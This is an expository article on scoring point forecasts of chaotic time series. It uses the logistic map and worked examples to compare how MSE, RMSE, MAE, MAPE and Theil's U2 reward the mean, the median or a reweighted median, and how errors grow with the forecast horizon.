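# Measuring the error of point forecasts of chaotic time series: MSE, RMSE, MAE, MAPE and Theil's U

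## What are the five measures, and what makes a chaotic series hard to score?

A point forecast predicts a future value of a time series as a single number, such as 31,000 megawatts for tomorrow's peak electricity demand, with no statement of uncertainty. Its error is the actual value minus the forecast. An error measure condenses many errors into one figure, which researchers and businesses use to choose between forecasting methods. Five measures are in common use: the mean squared error (MSE), its square root (RMSE), the mean absolute error (MAE), the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), and Theil's U, a ratio that goes back to the econometrician Henri Theil. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of methods in that field, lists MAE, RMSE and MAPE among the popular measures and describes MAPE as a favorite of practitioners.

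A chaotic series follows a fixed rule with no randomness, yet a tiny error in the estimate of its present state soon grows as large as the swings of the series itself. People who forecast chaotic series mostly borrow their measures from ordinary forecasting. *Turning Time Series into Algebraic Equations* (2026), for instance, tests forecasting models written as readable equations and uses RMSE and MAE alongside two scaled measures. On a chaotic series, though, the measures can rank the same two forecasts differently, even in a test on only five values.

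### Origins, horizons and out-of-sample tests

Every forecast starts from a forecast origin, the last time whose observed value the forecaster may use. The horizon is the number of steps from the origin to the time being forecast, so a forecast for Thursday from Monday's data has a horizon of three days. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) defines the forecast error as the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low.

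A model's errors on the data used to fit or select it are a poor guide to its errors on new data. A model with enough parameters can fit its training data perfectly and still forecast badly, as the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* points out. Forecasters therefore run an out-of-sample test, in which they score the forecasts on data held back from both fitting and selection. The textbook's rule of thumb is to hold back about 20 percent of the series, and at least as many values as the longest forecast horizon of interest.

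Such a test can use a fixed or a rolling origin. With a fixed origin, the forecaster starts from one point and forecasts one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on to the end of the test data. With a rolling origin, the horizon stays the same and the origin moves forward through the series, so each new observation becomes available for the next forecast. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) note in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* that a fixed origin is weak on a single series because it yields only one forecast at each horizon. Another drawback on a chaotic series is that the average mixes small errors from the first steps with very large ones from the last.

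Test data can easily enter a model by accident. Hewamalage and colleagues demonstrated this on a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous one plus a random shock. In theory, no method can forecast such a series better than predicting no change. They split the series into slow and fast components, forecast each with a separate model and tested the result on 1,000 steps. When they computed the components from the whole series, including the test data, the method had an RMSE of 3.12 and seemed to beat the no-change forecast, which had 3.46. When they recomputed the components at each forecast origin from past data alone, the RMSE rose to 5.65. In the first test, the slow components had carried information about the future into the model. Any smoothing or rescaling that uses the full series carries the same risk, and none of the five measures can detect it.

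The no-change forecast, also called the naive, persistence or random-walk forecast, sets the future value equal to the last observed one. The mean forecast sets every future value equal to the long-run average of the series. Both take almost no effort to produce, which makes them useful baselines for more elaborate forecasts.

### The logistic map, a chaotic series with an exact solution

A chaotic series is a bounded series from a deterministic rule under which nearby states separate exponentially on average. Repeatedly doubling a number also drives neighboring values apart exponentially, but the result is not chaotic because the numbers grow without bound. In a bounded series, the separating paths have to fold back over one another. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that urges forecasters to learn from the theory of dynamical systems, add that the series therefore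 never returns to precisely the same value, even without noise.

The running example here is the logistic map, which turns each value into the next by the rule

x(n+1) = 4x(n)(1 − x(n)),

with all values between 0 and 1. Biologists know it as a crude model of a population that grows when it is small and starves when it is large. From a start at x(0) = 0.2 the rule gives 0.64, then 0.9216, then 0.2890, then 0.8219, and the series goes on jumping about without settling down. (A few special starts do settle: 0.75, for one, maps to itself.)

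Most chaotic systems have no formula for their future, and the only way to learn the thousandth value is to compute the 999 before it. The logistic map is an exception. Write each value as x = (1 − cos φ)/2 for some angle φ. Then 4x(1 − x) equals 1 − cos² φ, which is sin² φ, which in turn is (1 − cos 2φ)/2. One application of the rule therefore does nothing except double the angle, and after n steps

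x(n) = (1 − cos(2^n θ))/2, where θ = arccos(1 − 2x(0)).

*On a generalization of the logistic map* (Poulin and Touchette, 2008) derives an equivalent formula with a squared sine. *Invariant density statistical quantifiers and a temperature for the logistic map* (Santos, Junior and colleagues, 2025) prints the cosine form with arccos(1 − x(0)), which must be a misprint because the formula would then return half the starting value at n = 0.

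For the start at 0.2, θ is arccos 0.6, or about 0.9273 radians. Thirteen doublings multiply it by 8,192, which gives 1,209 full turns plus 0.0314 radians. (1 − cos 0.0314)/2 is about 0.00025, so the series is almost zero at step 13.

The same formula shows how quickly a small error grows. Suppose the forecaster knows the rule exactly but believes the series began at 0.2001. The initial angle is off by 0.00025 radians. After five steps the forecast is 0.5815 and the actual value is 0.5854, which most people would consider a good forecast. After thirteen steps the error in the angle has grown to about two radians, and the forecast is 0.743 while the actual value is 0.00025.

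The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which small errors grow. A small error at x is multiplied in one step by the absolute value of the rule's slope, |4 − 8x|. In terms of the angle φ, that factor is 4|cos φ|, and its logarithm averages ln 4 − ln 2 = ln 2 when φ is spread evenly. Poulin and Touchette also get ln 2, about 0.693, which means that small errors double per step on average. The Lyapunov time is one divided by the exponent, here about 1.44 steps. As a rough rule, the error of a good forecast grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in each Lyapunov time, according to *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (2025).

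Measuring forecast horizons in Lyapunov times makes them comparable across systems. The Lorenz system, a simplified three-variable model of atmospheric convection, has a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.906 per unit of its own time. *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* estimates an exponent of 0.0153 for another standard test system, introduced by René Thomas. Forecasting ten time units ahead is very hard in the Lorenz system, where it spans about nine Lyapunov times, but in Thomas's system it spans less than a sixth of one.

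However, the rate of error growth varies considerably around its average. Near x = 0.5 the slope of the logistic rule is close to zero and errors nearly vanish in one step, while near 0 and 1 they roughly quadruple. The difficulty of a forecast therefore depends on the current value of the series, so two short tests of the same method on the same system can give quite different scores.

Individual values may be out of reach at long horizons, but their distribution is not. Repeated doubling scatters the angle evenly around the circle for almost every starting value. Since x = (1 − cos φ)/2 changes with φ at the rate √(x(1 − x)), an even spread of angles between 0 and π gives x the density

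1/(π√(x(1 − x))).

Santos and colleagues obtain the same density differently, by repeatedly applying the map to an arbitrary starting distribution until the distribution stops changing. The mean and variance of x follow from the angle. Its cosine averages 0, so the mean is 1/2. Its squared cosine averages 1/2, so the variance is a quarter of that, or 1/8, and the standard deviation is about 0.354.

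This density is U-shaped, lowest in the middle and rising without limit toward 0 and 1. The series spends about 20 percent of its time below 0.1 and another 20 percent above 0.9, but only 13 percent between 0.4 and 0.6, so it is seldom near its average. Values very close to zero occur regularly, with about one step in a hundred at or below 0.00025, the value at step 13.

### Formulas, units and ranges

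Let y(t) be the actual value at time t, e(t) the forecast error, and N the number of forecasts in the test. Σ means the sum over all N forecasts, and "abs" means the absolute value.

| Measure | Formula | Unit | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | (1/N) Σ e(t)² | square of the data's unit | 0 upward |
| RMSE | √MSE | the data's unit | 0 upward |
| MAE | (1/N) Σ abs e(t) | the data's unit | 0 upward |
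| MAPE | (100/N) Σ abs e(t) / abs y(t) | percent | 0 upward; undefined if any y(t) is 0 |
| U2 | RMSE of the forecast / RMSE of the no-change forecast | none | 0 upward; 1 means no better than no change |

A perfect forecast scores zero on all five measures. MSE, RMSE and MAE have no upper limit in general, but on the logistic map they cannot exceed 1 if the forecasts, like the series itself, stay between 0 and 1.

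Squaring gives large errors extra weight. The Economics Network's *Understanding the construction and interpretation of forecast evaluation statistics*, a teaching note, illustrates this with two invented sets of forecasts. In both sets the absolute errors add up to 10 and the MAE is the same. The MSE is 2.57 for the set whose errors are similar in size and 7.43 for the set in which a single error accounts for 7 of the 10.

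RMSE is the square root of MSE, so it still emphasizes large errors, but it is in the same units as the series, as *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) notes in its list of forecast metrics. If a series is in megawatts, its RMSE is also in megawatts, while its MSE is in squared megawatts, which are hard to interpret. RMSE is never smaller than MAE on the same errors. The two are equal only when all the errors have the same size, and a wide gap between them is a sign that a few large errors dominate.

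MAE, MSE and RMSE all depend on the scale of the data, so converting a series from dollars to yen changes all three. To use an example from Hewamalage and colleagues, an MAE of 10 is presumably quite good for a series that averages 1,000 and very bad for one that averages 1.

MAPE and U2 remove the scale in different ways. MAPE divides each error by the actual value at that moment. The result has no unit, which is much of its appeal, but it makes sense only when the scale's zero is not arbitrary. *Evaluating forecast accuracy* gives the example of temperature, where a percentage error is meaningless in Celsius or Fahrenheit because both scales have an arbitrary zero. The theoretical study *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) restricts the absolute percentage error to strictly positive quantities. The logistic series stays strictly positive from almost every starting value, but it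 comes arbitrarily close to zero.

U2 divides once, at the end, and by an error instead of a value. *MCDFN* (2024), a paper on forecasting demand in supply chains, writes it out as the RMSE of the model over the RMSE of a forecast that repeats the previous observation. The documentation of the software package macroforecast's *theil_u2* gives the same formula and recommends it as a sanity check against a random walk. A U2 of 0.6 means that the forecast's RMSE is 60 percent of the no-change forecast's, and anything above 1 means that repeating the last value would have done better. (Theil's name also belongs to an older coefficient, U1, with a different formula.)

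On a single test, the five measures can give at most three different rankings of a set of forecasts. MSE, RMSE and U2 always give the same ranking, because taking the square root of MSE preserves order and U2 divides every forecast's RMSE by the same number. MAE and MAPE can each give a different one.

RMSE, MAE and MAPE often rank forecasts in the same order. *Evaluating forecast accuracy* compares three simple forecasts of quarterly beer production in Australia. Repeating the value from the same quarter of the previous year is best on all three measures, with an RMSE of 14.3 megalitres, an MAE of 13.4 megalitres and a MAPE of 3.17 percent. The mean forecast is second, with 38.5, 34.8 and 8.28 percent, and the no-change forecast is last, with 62.7, 57.4 and 14.18 percent. These figures imply that production was roughly 400 megalitres a quarter, so the values were far from zero and the errors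 were small relative to them, neither of which is true of the logistic map.

### Four forecasts of five values

This example again starts the map at 0.2. It compares four forecasts out of sample on steps 9 to 13, using a rolling origin and a one-step horizon. The first origin is step 8, where the value is 0.4020.

The first entry, the rounded-map forecast, is made by someone who knows the rule but can read the latest value only to two decimals. At step 8 the forecaster sees 0.40 and forecasts 4 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.96 for step 9. The forecasts for steps 10 to 13 are 0.1536, 0.51, 1 and 0. The table compares this near-perfect method with three others: the constant 0.5, which is the mean forecast for this series, the constant 0, and the no-change forecast. It gives the actual values and the error of each forecast.

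| Step | Actual value | Rounded map | Constant 0.5 | Constant 0 | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9616 | 0.0016 | 0.4616 | 0.9616 | 0.5596 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | −0.0058 | −0.3522 | 0.1478 | −0.8137 |
| 11 | 0.5039 | −0.0061 | 0.0039 | 0.5039 | 0.3561 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | −0.0001 | 0.4999 | 0.9999 | 0.4960 |
| 13 | 0.00025 | 0.0002 | −0.4998 | 0.0002 | −0.9997 |

The rounded-map errors reflect the map's uneven slope. Rounding 0.1478 up to 0.15 introduces an error of 0.0022, which grows to 0.0061 one step later. Rounding 0.5039 down to 0.50 introduces a larger error, 0.0039, but the map is nearly flat there, so the error shrinks to 0.00006 one step later.

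RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error. For the constant 0.5, the squared errors are 0.2130, 0.1240, 0.00002, 0.2499 and 0.2498, which sum to 0.8368. The sums for the other forecasts are 0.0000726 for the rounded map, 2.2003 for the constant 0 and 2.3475 for no change. Dividing each sum by five gives an MSE of 0.0000145 for the rounded map, 0.1674 for the constant 0.5, 0.4401 for the constant 0 and 0.4695 for no change. Their square roots, 0.0038, 0.4091, 0.6634 and 0.6852, are in the RMSE column below. Dividing each RMSE by 0.6852, the value for no change, gives U2.

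| Forecast | MSE | RMSE | MAE | U2 | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded map | 0.000015 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 21% |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 40,600% |
| Constant 0 | 0.440 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 100% |
| No change | 0.470 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1 | 81,300% |

These figures use unrounded values because rounding visibly changes the MAPE. Using 0.00025 for step 13 instead of the more exact 0.000246 gives a MAPE of about 40,000 percent for the constant 0.5.

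With only five values, the table partly reflects chance. The map's density gives long-run figures for comparison. Over a long test, the constant 0.5 has an RMSE equal to the standard deviation, 0.354, somewhat better than its 0.41 here. The constant 0 has an MSE of 1/8 + 1/4 and an RMSE of 0.61. Successive values of the map are uncorrelated, so the no-change forecast has an MSE of twice the variance, or 1/4, and an RMSE of 0.5. The no-change forecast therefore beats the constant 0 on RMSE in the long run, and the opposite order in the table is due to chance. The constant 0.5 beats the constant 0 both in the table and in the long run.

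At that lead, however, the measures disagree about the ranking. All five rank the rounded map first and the no-change forecast last, but MSE, RMSE, MAE and U2 rank the constant 0.5 above the constant 0, and only MAPE reverses the two. MAPE is 100 percent for a forecaster who always answers zero and 40,600 percent, about 400 times as high, for one who always answers 0.5, the long-run average.

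## What kind of forecast does each measure reward?

In the five-value test, MAPE favored the constant 0 over the constant 0.5 because different forecasts give a low MAPE and a low RMSE. A forecaster who is unsure of the next value must still forecast a single number. The probabilities the forecaster assigns to the possible values form the predictive distribution. Its mean and median often differ, and either would be a reasonable forecast.

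An error measure is consistent for a feature of the predictive distribution, such as its mean, if reporting that feature gives the lowest expected score whatever the distribution looks like. Let S(x, y) be the score of the forecast x when the actual value turns out to be y, and let T be the feature. Then S is consistent for T if

E S(T, Y) ≤ E S(x, Y)

for every forecast x and every predictive distribution. Here Y is the unknown future value and E is the average over its distribution. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, explain the idea through a directive, an instruction such as "issue the expected value." Under a consistent measure, a forecaster loses nothing on average by following the directive.

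### A deterministic rule still leaves a distribution

The logistic map involves no chance, so a forecaster who knew the present value exactly would need no probabilities, but in practice nobody knows it exactly. In *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for actuaries, Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023) warn against hoping that the known inputs fully determine an outcome such as an insurance claim. The warning also applies to a chaotic system, where the exact state determines the outcome but a rounded reading of it does not.

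Suppose an instrument shows 0.30, rounded to two decimals, so the true value lies between 0.295 and 0.305. In terms of the angle φ from the map's exact solution, x = (1 − cos φ)/2, this interval is 0.0218 radians wide. Under the map's long-run density, every angle was equally likely before the reading. After the reading, the angles inside the interval are still equally likely, and all others are ruled out.

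Each step of the map doubles the width of the interval. After six steps the interval is 1.40 radians wide, and the series can take any value from 0.063 to 0.664. Running the rule from exactly 0.30 gives 0.321 at step six, but that is one of many values compatible with the reading. After twelve steps the interval spans 14 full turns, and the predictive distribution is almost the same as the long-run density.

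### The mean, the median and the reweighted median

Squared error is the simplest case. If m is the mean of the predictive distribution, then for any forecast x

E(Y − x)² = E(Y − m)² + (m − x)².

The cross term, 2(m − x)E(Y − m), vanishes because Y − m averages zero. The forecast doesn't affect the variance, E(Y − m)², and the remaining term, (m − x)², is zero only when x = m. MSE is therefore consistent for the mean. Over a long test, RMSE and U2 also reward the mean, because they rank forecasts as MSE does. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* recounts Leonard Savage's 1971 proof that, among the measures consistent for the mean, squared error is the only one, up to a constant factor, that depends solely on the difference between forecast and actual value.

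For absolute error, imagine raising the forecast x by a tiny amount δ. The error grows by δ if the actual value lies below x and shrinks by δ if it lies above. The expected error therefore changes by

δ × [P(Y < x) − P(Y > x)],

where P stands for probability. Raising the forecast helps as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, and hurts once more than half lies below. The expected error is lowest at the median, so MAE is consistent for the median.

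When the predictive distribution is symmetric, its mean and median are equal, so MSE and MAE reward the same forecast. The long-run density of the logistic map is symmetric around 0.5, so 0.5 is the best constant forecast under both measures. On skewed data the median can be a poor guide. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, describes products whose sales follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.05, 0.3 or 0.6 units per period. The median is zero in all three cases, so the MAE is lowest for a forecast of zero sales, which would lead a shop to stock none of these products.

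The argument for absolute percentage error is the same, except that the change δ becomes δ/y, so an outcome of 0.1 counts ten times as much as an outcome of 1. The best forecast is the point that splits this weight evenly, which is the median of the distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y, where f is the original density. This holds if the values are positive and the total weight is finite. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* derives this result from the general theorem that multiplying a consistent measure by a weight w(y) makes it consistent for the same feature of the distribution with density proportional to w(y)f(y).

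The reweighted median lies below the ordinary median, M. Each value is weighted by its reciprocal, so any value below M has more weight than any value above it. The two sides hold equal probability, so the lower side holds more than half of the weight, and the point that splits the weight evenly is below M.

For example, the average roll of a die is 3.5, and any number from 3 to 4 is a median. *Error measures* reports an expected MAPE of 71 percent for always forecasting 3.5, 61 percent for 3 and 52 percent for 2. MAPE is lowest at 2 because it weights each error by the reciprocal of the roll. The weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which sum to 2.45, and the running total passes half of that at 2.

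All three targets are easy to calculate for the density ye^(−y), a gamma distribution that *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) uses as an example. Its mean is 2 and its median is about 1.678. Dividing the density by y leaves e^(−y), whose median is ln 2, or about 0.693. A forecaster who believed this distribution would therefore have to report about a third of the expected value to minimize the expected MAPE.

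The reading of 0.30 on the logistic map leads to a similar spread. Six steps later, the possible values of x correspond to angles φ between 0.508 and 1.904 radians, all equally likely. The mean of x = (1 − cos φ)/2 over this interval is 0.336. Since x increases with φ over the interval, the median is the value of x at the midpoint, 1.206 radians, which is 0.322. For the reweighted median, the weight is 1/x = 1/sin²(φ/2), whose integral is −2 cot(φ/2). Half the weight therefore lies on each side of the angle where cot(φ/2) equals the average of its values at the two ends, 3.855 and 0.712. That average is 2.283, so the reweighted median is x = 1/(1 + 2.283²) = 0.161. The table gives the expected scores of the three forecasts.

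| Forecast for step six | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.336, the mean | 0.1798 | 0.1569 | 80% |
| 0.322, the median | 0.1803 | 0.1566 | 77% |
| 0.161, the reweighted median | 0.2508 | 0.1986 | 54% |

Each of the three forecasts has the lowest expected error on its own measure. The mean and the median are almost tied on all three measures, and running the rule from 0.30 gives 0.321, which does about as well as either. Moving from the mean to 0.161 cuts the expected MAPE by about a third but raises the RMSE by about 40 percent. All three forecasts are based on the same knowledge of the system, so the better MAPE reflects no gain in skill. Taggart and Loveday likewise argue that when developers tune a model to a score, the score can improve without a gain in skill because the forecasts shift toward whatever it rewards. Their main example is SEEPS, a measure for rainfall forecasts.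 With identical predictive distributions, it can favor much wetter forecasts in dry climates and much drier ones in wet climates.

### Gneiting's simulation

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Tilmann Gneiting simulated a case in which common measures rank an expert below someone who always gives the same answer. The series is a volatile daily asset value, Y(t) = Z(t)². Z(t) follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance

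σ²(t) = 0.20 Z(t−1)² + 0.75 σ²(t−1) + 0.05.

A large value on one day raises the variance on the next, much as in financial markets. In the long run the values average 1.

Three forecasters predict the next day's value. The statistician knows the process and the current variance, and forecasts σ²(t), the true mean. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Gneiting scored 100,000 successive forecasts from each on squared, absolute, percentage and relative error. Relative error divides each absolute error by the forecast instead of the actual value. The last row of the table is for a fourth forecaster, who knows as much as the statistician but gives the best forecast for each measure.

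| Forecaster | MSE | MAE | MAPE | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 25.8 million % | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 139.6 million % | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 1.4 million % | 19.24 |
| Best number for each measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 100% | 0.75 |

Among the first three, only MSE ranks the statistician first. The pessimist wins on MAE and MAPE, and the optimist wins on relative error.

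The pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on MAE because the statistician reports the mean, while MAE rewards the median, which for this skewed distribution is only 0.455σ²(t). The pessimist forecasts almost zero, so the error each day is almost the whole value. Since the values average 1, the pessimist's MAE is just below 1, and the statistician's happens to be slightly higher. A forecaster who knows what the statistician knows but reports the median has an MAE of 0.86, lower than both.

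Percentage error poses a deeper problem, because here it has no best positive forecast. The density of a squared normal variable rises like 1/√y near zero. Dividing by y gives 1/(y√y), and the area under that curve between zero and any positive number is infinite. More than half of the weight therefore lies below any positive forecast, however low. The logistic map's long-run density rises in the same way near zero, so the expected MAPE of any positive forecast is infinite in both cases.

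In a finite sample, the few smallest values carry most of the weight in the MAPE, so the constant forecast with the lowest MAPE lies close to them and tends to fall as the sample grows. Gneiting's fourth forecaster therefore predicts 0.0000000001 every day. This is negligible next to almost any actual value, so the error is practically 100 percent of that value, and the MAPE is 100 percent, a score that someone who knew nothing about the process could also get.

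Relative error has the opposite bias. Its best forecast in the simulation is 2.366σ²(t), more than twice the mean. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* derives the best forecasts for two broad families of such measures and warns that they can reward either pessimism or optimism. According to *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* (2017), selecting a method by MAPE systematically favors methods that predict too low.

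The MAE reversal also occurs between forecasters more plausible than the optimist and the pessimist. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated 10,000 products whose time to failure is the sum of three random parts. Two of their forecasters know the first two parts of each sum. One also has the correct distribution for the third part, which averages one month, while the other wrongly believes that it averages half a month. When both report means, the mistaken forecaster has the lower MAE, 0.706 against 0.729. When both report medians, the better-informed forecaster has the lower MAE, 0.686 against 0.754. MSE ranks the mean forecasts correctly, with 0.987 for the better-informed forecaster and 1.229 for the mistaken one.

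The reason is again skewness. The true median of the third part is about 0.69 months, which is closer to the mistaken mean of 0.5 than to the correct mean of 1. The mistake happens to move the forecast closer to the median, which is the forecast that MAE rewards.

### Pooled RMSE and average RMSE

MSE and RMSE always rank forecasts in the same order on one pooled set of errors, but their rankings can differ when a researcher splits a test into windows, computes the RMSE of each window and averages the results. This design suits a chaotic series because one run provides little evidence, so the forecaster starts again from several points.

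Averaging RMSE over several windows can rank two models differently from averaging MSE. Suppose the first model has an RMSE of 1 in one window and 5 in another of equal length, and the second model has 3.5 in both. The first model has the lower average RMSE (3 against 3.5), but the second has the lower average MSE (12.25 against (1 + 25)/2 = 13). Pooling all the errors and taking the root once gives 3.61 for the first model and 3.5 for the second, the same ranking as the average MSE.

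The gap arises because the average MSE equals the square of the average RMSE plus the variance of the window RMSEs. This sum is 9 + 4 for the first model and 12.25 + 0 for the second. Averaging RMSE leaves out the variance, so it penalizes uneven accuracy across windows less than averaging MSE does. Chaotic series themselves produce such unevenness, because errors grow much faster from some states than from others.

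Averaging RMSE over windows can also change which forecast scores best. If each window holds a single forecast, its RMSE is the absolute error, so the average over windows is the MAE, which rewards the median. With very long windows, each RMSE settles near the root of the expected squared error, and the mean is best again. Two papers can therefore both report an "RMSE" but reward different forecasts, and readers can't tell unless the papers state how they averaged it.

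Averaging MSE is not always the safer choice, particularly across series of different sizes. In *Forecasting and loss functions*, Fildes and Makridakis (1988) found that good MSE results in a forecasting competition with 1,001 series were due solely to performance on a small number of the series, an effect of scale. This is less of a problem when averaging over windows of one chaotic series, because they share a scale.

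### Should the target come first?

Gneiting advises people who request forecasts to tell the forecaster in advance either the error measure or the target feature, such as the mean or the median. Disclosing the measure lets the forecaster report the number that suits it, while naming a feature requires scoring the forecast with a measure consistent for that feature. Fissler and colleagues give actuaries the same advice. Gneiting does not object to using several measures at once, provided they are all consistent for the same target.

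Organizations often do otherwise. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* cites the US Census Bureau's plans to check its population estimates against the 2010 census with five measures, including RMSE and MAPE. Gneiting called it impossible for estimates to minimize both, because the two measures have different targets. The paper also cites three surveys of businesses, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44 to 52 percent of respondents used absolute percentage error and no more than 10 percent used squared error. Absolute percentage error rewards forecasting the median of a reweighted distribution, which presumably few of those respondents wanted.

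The forecasting researcher Stephan Kolassa made a similar argument in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on another forecasting competition. Every point forecast summarizes a predictive distribution, even if the forecaster never writes that distribution down, and each measure rewards a different one-number summary. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* builds on this argument and recommends putting more effort into forecasting the distribution itself, since the point forecast that suits a given measure follows from it.

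That paper also points out that the best MSE forecast of a total is the sum of the best MSE forecasts of its parts, because means add up. The best forecasts under the other measures generally do not. For two independent series with the gamma distribution above, the best MAPE forecasts are 0.693 each, which sum to 1.386, but the best MAPE forecast of their total is 2.674. A company that wants its regional forecasts to add up to the national one therefore cannot also minimise MAPE at every level.

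The main objection to evaluating a model with the same measure used to estimate it predates Gneiting's paper. Fildes and Makridakis argued that any single forecast has too many uses for such matching to be practical, and that there was little evidence it would change how methods compare. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* likewise finds only small discrepancies between measures in a large empirical comparison.

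The point about many users holds if they all have to share a single number. A grid operator who fears a shortage wants an estimate that demand will seldom exceed, which none of the five measures rewards. A trader on the same market may want the mean. But these differences are a reason to give them different numbers. Gneiting proposes that competitions using measures with different targets should let participants submit a separate forecast for each measure. A full predictive distribution would serve every user. For the logistic map, producing one takes little computation, by running the rule from many starting values between 0.295 and 0.305. It takes much more for a large weather model, and it is impossible for someone who receives only a finished point forecast.

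Matching the forecast to the measure changes the results only if the predictive distribution is wide enough. One step after the reading of 0.30, the logistic map's value must lie between 0.832 and 0.848, and the mean, the median and the reweighted median are within 0.0001 of one another. Fildes and Makridakis are right at that horizon, where the choice of target hardly matters. Five steps later, the best MAPE forecast is half the median, so a forecaster has to know which measure will apply.

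## How do RMSE and MAE change as a chaotic forecast looks further ahead?

The error of a chaotic forecast grows with the horizon until it is about as large as the fluctuations of the series, but RMSE and MAE grow at different rates. At intermediate horizons, a constant forecast can have a lower RMSE than a model that is still exactly right 40 percent of the time, even though the model has the lower MAE.

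### Growth while errors are small

For the logistic map, the exact solution shows how much any small error grows. The map starts at x(0) = (1 − cos θ)/2 and reaches x(n) = (1 − cos 2^n θ)/2 after n steps. A tiny change dθ in the angle changes x(0) by ½ sin θ dθ and x(n) by ½ · 2^n sin(2^n θ) dθ. Dividing the second change by the first gives the growth factor of the error:

2^n sin(2^n θ)/sin θ.

For a start at 0.2, sin θ is 0.8 and the factor after five steps is about 39 in absolute value, so an initial error of 0.0001 becomes 0.0039. This matches the gap found earlier between 0.5815 and 0.5854. The factor is about 455 for a start at 0.001 and zero for a start at 0.5.

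The typical growth over all starting points is the geometric mean of these factors, which comes from averaging their logarithms. It is 2^n, which matches the Lyapunov exponent of ln 2.

RMSE depends on the average of the squared factors, which is much larger. The double-angle formula turns sin(2^n θ)/sin θ into a product of n terms, 2 cos θ, 2 cos 2θ, 2 cos 4θ and so on. The square of each term averages 2, and for these angles the average of the product equals the product of the averages, 2^n. Multiplying by the square of the leading 2^n gives an average squared factor of 8^n. RMSE therefore grows by a factor of 8^(n/2) over n steps, or about 2.83 per step. The average absolute factor, which determines MAE, has no equally simple formula, but numerical integration gives the values below.

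| Steps ahead | Typical error | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.2 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 14.7 | 22.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 34 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 77 | 181 |

These factors assume that the initial error has the same tiny size everywhere. A few fast-growing cases dominate the RMSE. After five steps, about 90 percent of the MSE comes from starts below 0.0024 or above 0.9976, where the series spends only 6 percent of its time. From these starts, the error roughly quadruples at each step, because a value near 1 is followed by one near 0, and a value near 0 takes several steps to move away. Only about 8 percent of starts have a growth factor above 181. MAE gives the fast-growing cases less weight, but they still raise it to more than twice the typical error.

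The growth rate of the RMSE is therefore a poor estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. Fitting a line to the logarithm of the RMSE would give a slope of ½ ln 8, or about 1.04 per step, instead of 0.693. Averaging the logarithms of the individual errors gives the correct value.

Other chaotic systems also have regions where small errors grow quickly. The path of the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection, circles in one of two wings and switches between them at irregular times. Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, describe strong local instability near the origin, where a small difference determines which wing the path enters next. They trained neural networks on Lorenz data with 10 percent noise, and two of their three training methods did not accurately reproduce the motion in this region.

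### Saturation

Exponential growth has to end because the series is bounded. Suppose the forecast F has completely lost track of the actual value Y but still moves like the series. The two are then independent, with the same mean and the same variance σ². The variances add, so

E(F − Y)² = σ² + σ² = 2σ²,

and the RMSE is √2 σ. The RMSE of the mean forecast is only σ, so the lost forecast is 41 percent worse, although it looks far more like the real series. For the logistic map, the two RMSEs are 0.500 and 0.354.

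The MAEs follow from the angles. If the forecast has angle α and the actual value has angle β, the difference between them is

(cos β − cos α)/2 = sin((α + β)/2) · sin((α − β)/2).

When α and β are independent and evenly spread, so are the two half-angles. The absolute value of a sine averages 2/π, so the lost forecast's MAE is (2/π)² = 4/π², or 0.405. The mean forecast's absolute error is ½ |cos β|, which averages 1/π, or 0.318. The lost forecast's MAE is therefore only 27 percent higher than the mean forecast's.

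The whole path from small errors to saturation can be calculated if the initial error is in the angle. Suppose the forecaster misjudges θ by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation s. After n steps the angle error is 2^n times as large, and averaging over all starting points gives

RMSE(n) = ½ √(1 − exp(−4^n s²/2)).

The table uses s = 0.01 radians, which corresponds to an error of at most about 0.005 in x. Averaging the absolute error in the same way gives the MAE.

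| Steps ahead | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.041 |
| 6 | 0.215 | 0.157 |
| 7 | 0.374 | 0.284 |
| 8 | 0.490 | 0.395 |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.405 |
| Mean forecast, any horizon | 0.354 | 0.318 |

Here the RMSE at first doubles at each step, instead of growing by a factor of 2.83. An angle error of a given size means a smaller error in x near 0 and 1, which exactly offsets the faster growth there. The RMSE's growth rate therefore depends on the kind of measurement error as well as on the system.

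At step 6, the model has a lower RMSE and a lower MAE than the mean forecast. At step 7, its RMSE is higher but its MAE is still lower. At step 8, both are higher.

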